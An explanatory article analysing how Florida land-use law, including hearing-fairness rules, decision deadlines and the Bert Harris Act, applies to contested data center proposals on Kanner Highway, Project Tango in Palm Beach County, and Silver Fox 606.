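A parent's statement that data centers are unhealthy would be weak evidence against the Kanner Highway application. Nighttime sound measurements at the school and nearby homes, together with an engineer's estimate of how much noise the cooling fans would add, could support a denial or a strict noise limit. Residents could gather similar evidence on generator exhaust or water capacity once they know the design.

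The commissioners also have to avoid prejudging the case. Under *Jennings v. Dade County* (1991), the parties are entitled to a fair hearing, and private lobbying of commissioners can be grounds for overturning the result. Commissioners can legitimately look for options to "stop" a project when they are considering legislation, but doing so is risky if they may later have to judge the application. The developer's lawyers will presumably keep a recording of the December discussion as possible evidence of prejudgment.

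Residents can sue if the commissioners approve a project that conflicts with the comprehensive plan, generally within 30 days under section 163.3215 of the Florida Statutes. In the best-known example, *Pinecrest Lakes v. Shidel* (2001), the Fourth District Court of Appeal upheld an order to demolish apartment buildings in Jensen Beach because Martin County had approved them in violation of its plan. The developer had built them while a neighbor's lawsuit was pending. A 2019 amendment made such lawsuits riskier for residents by letting the winning side recover attorney fees.

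### How long the county can take

The county can't hold the application until the moratorium ends. Section 125.022 gives a county 30 days to tell an applicant whether its application is complete. Once it is complete, the county has 120 days to make a final decision, or 180 days if the decision requires a public hearing. The applicant can agree to an extension.

Breckenridge's statement that the Kanner Highway application met the requirements suggests that it was complete on October 27. If so, the longer deadline would fall on April 25, 2027, six months before the moratorium expires and about two months before the state's data center study is due. SB 180's freeze on stricter local rules would still be in force, making it hard for the county to adopt new standards before it had to decide.

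The same statute generally bars a county from requiring a state permit before processing a local application. This helps explain why Project Tango could reach its July hearing before any water agency had reviewed it, as Inside Climate News reported. Martin County can ask for a water estimate and a cooling design, and it can condition approval on the developer obtaining its state permits before construction.

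### Compensation under the Bert Harris Act

Even a lawful restriction can cost a local government money. Florida's Bert J. Harris, Jr., Private Property Rights Protection Act, section 70.001 of the Florida Statutes, lets an owner seek compensation when a government action "inordinately" burdens an existing use or a vested right to a specific use. Under the act, an existing use includes a future use that is reasonably foreseeable, suitable for the land and compatible with its neighbors, if that prospect has already raised the property's market value.

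Compensation covers the loss in market value. If an appraiser valued a property at $20 million with the right to build a data center and $8 million without it, the owner could claim $12 million, but not the profits it hoped to make from running the servers. The owner has to send the government a notice and an appraisal at least 90 days before suing, and the government must respond with a settlement offer, such as allowing a smaller building or buying the land.

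*Ocean Concrete v. Indian River County* (2018) should worry local officials more than any other case. A company bought industrial land about an hour north of Indiantown for a concrete plant, which the zoning allowed. Neighbors objected, and the county removed concrete plants from the district's permitted uses while the company was seeking approval. The trial judge ruled for the county, but the Fourth District reversed the ruling on the Bert Harris claim.

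If the Kanner Highway land is already zoned for data centers, a permanent ban could lead to a similar claim. If the land is agricultural and the commissioners refuse to rezone it, the developer would have to show that a data center there was reasonably foreseeable. That is much harder to show for land that is beside a school and has no history of industrial use.

The act mostly excludes temporary restrictions, but one that lasts more than a year may qualify as an inordinate burden. This probably explains why so many Florida counties chose one-year moratoriums. Extending a moratorium in October 2027 would add the risk that it qualifies as an inordinate burden.

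Neighbors can't claim compensation under the act if an approved data center lowers the value of their homes. In *City of Jacksonville v. Smith* (2015), the First District ruled against owners who sought compensation after the city built a fire station next to their lot. The act protects owners only when the government restricts their own land. A county that considers only its exposure to lawsuits therefore has an incentive to approve a data center.

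### Project Tango

Project Tango would put data centers and warehouses on about 202 acres near Saddle View Elementary School and Arden, a community of 2,300 homes. An FPL gas plant next door makes the land attractive to data center companies.

The county had approved data processing there long before the current dispute. It first approved the commerce center on April 28, 2016, according to a Palm Beach County staff report, and last approved changes in January 2025. The landowner, PBA Holdings, then asked to increase the data center space from about 200,000 square feet to nearly 1.8 million, in at least 11 buildings up to 75 feet tall, according to Stet News' *Neighborhood outrage knocks data center off fast track* (2025).

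The hearing moved from December to April and then to July 15, 2026. The county's freeze on July 7 did not stop PBA's request, which was already on file. By then a second owner had its own plan for part of the site. TPA Group, an Atlanta developer, had bought 60 acres there in 2023 for $36 million, according to Stet News' *Project Tango* (2026). Palm Beach County's *Project Tango* page describes the competing versions:

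| Plan | Data center space | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Existing approved site plan | 200,000 square feet | Already approved |
| PBA's request, late 2025 | 1,792,000 | County commission |
| PBA's revised request, April 2026 | 1,032,000 | County commission |
| PBA's smaller plan under existing approvals | 752,000, with offices | County staff |
| TPA's plan, plus the approved 200,000 | 1,357,000 | Possibly county staff |

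The delay helped the neighbors. PBA cut its data center space by 42 percent and added a sound study and a 216,000-square-foot building to enclose cooling equipment and transformers. But the whole development shrank by less than 3 percent because PBA added warehouses.

Earthjustice, writing for the residents' alliance on June 30, argued that a hyperscale AI data center was "a completely different animal" from the warehouses and server farm approved in 2016. This is persuasive as a description of the buildings but harder to argue legally, because the county's code has one category for data and information processing, and under *Rinker Materials v. City of North Miami* (1973), courts must resolve ambiguous zoning language in favor of the owner. Residents have a better argument against the requested increase in space, which PBA had no approval to build.

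Before the December hearing, Mayor Sara Baxter said she would oppose the project unless its owners could prove "beyond a doubt" that it was "absolutely safe." That is a higher standard than *Snyder* allows. A denial would be easier to defend in court if it were based on a specific problem with noise, traffic or the comprehensive plan.

It is unclear whether the July 15 hearing went ahead or, if it did, how the commissioners voted. On August 27, they discussed Project Tango as a lesson for the moratorium. Commissioner Sachs complained that the county had not known who owned the project, WLRN reported. PBA and TPA were on public record as the landowners, so Sachs probably meant the company that would use the data center. Sachs spoke about the project in the past tense, which weakly suggests that the commission had already dealt with it.

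Even after a denial in July, PBA could still have pursued its 752,000-square-foot plan, which county staff can approve without a commission vote. TPA was in a weaker position because it had filed only a request for a pre-application review. Unless it filed a full application before July 7, the freeze probably applied to its plan. That mattered to neighbors because TPA's drawings showed outdoor generators and chillers, while PBA had promised to enclose the noisy equipment.

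For Martin County, the important difference is which approvals each developer already had. A decade of approvals protected part of Project Tango regardless of what the commissioners decided, while the Kanner Highway developer may have only an application.

### Fair notice and protection

The developer's argument is that it should know the rules before it spends money. Without a fixed cutoff, a county could wait for a developer to pay for the surveys, engineering and traffic studies that a large application requires, then change the rules because neighbors objected. A cutoff also protects people with less money, such as a family that has applied to build a workshop or divide a farm.

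Residents can answer that this developer probably had weeks of public warning and may have applied to beat the moratorium. Children at the nearby school would hear the same fan noise whether the developer filed in September or November, and the building could operate for decades.

The residents are right about the consequences, but the county kept accepting applications while it wrote the moratorium, so it should give this application a proper hearing. It can still protect the school by requiring a full study of noise, water and emissions, and denying the project if the evidence shows that it violates the county's existing standards.

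### How the rules apply to Silver Fox

Silver Fox 606 withdrew its first application in April and can't use that filing date, so its position depends on whether and when it filed again. If the company filed soon after September 1, the pending-ordinance rule would be a weak basis for stopping it, because the council had just voted not to proceed with a moratorium. By October 26, the council had scheduled two readings, so a new application would have been much more vulnerable.

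Under *Pasco County*, the company's purchase of its land would not by itself create a vested right, and the village never approved the company's first site plan. If the company's lawyer is right that the heavy industrial district allows data centers, the company has a stronger position at a hearing than a developer who needs a rezoning, because the council would have to identify a requirement that the site plan failed to meet in order to reject it. Section 166.033 sets the same 120- and 180-day deadlines for the village as the county faces.

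*Ocean Concrete* also closely resembles Silver Fox's situation. In both, a buyer acquired industrial land for a use that the zoning appeared to allow, and neighbors objected. A one-year pause would probably not justify compensation, but a later ban might. If the ban reduced the land's value by $10 million, a successful claim would cost the village about $1,470 per resident.
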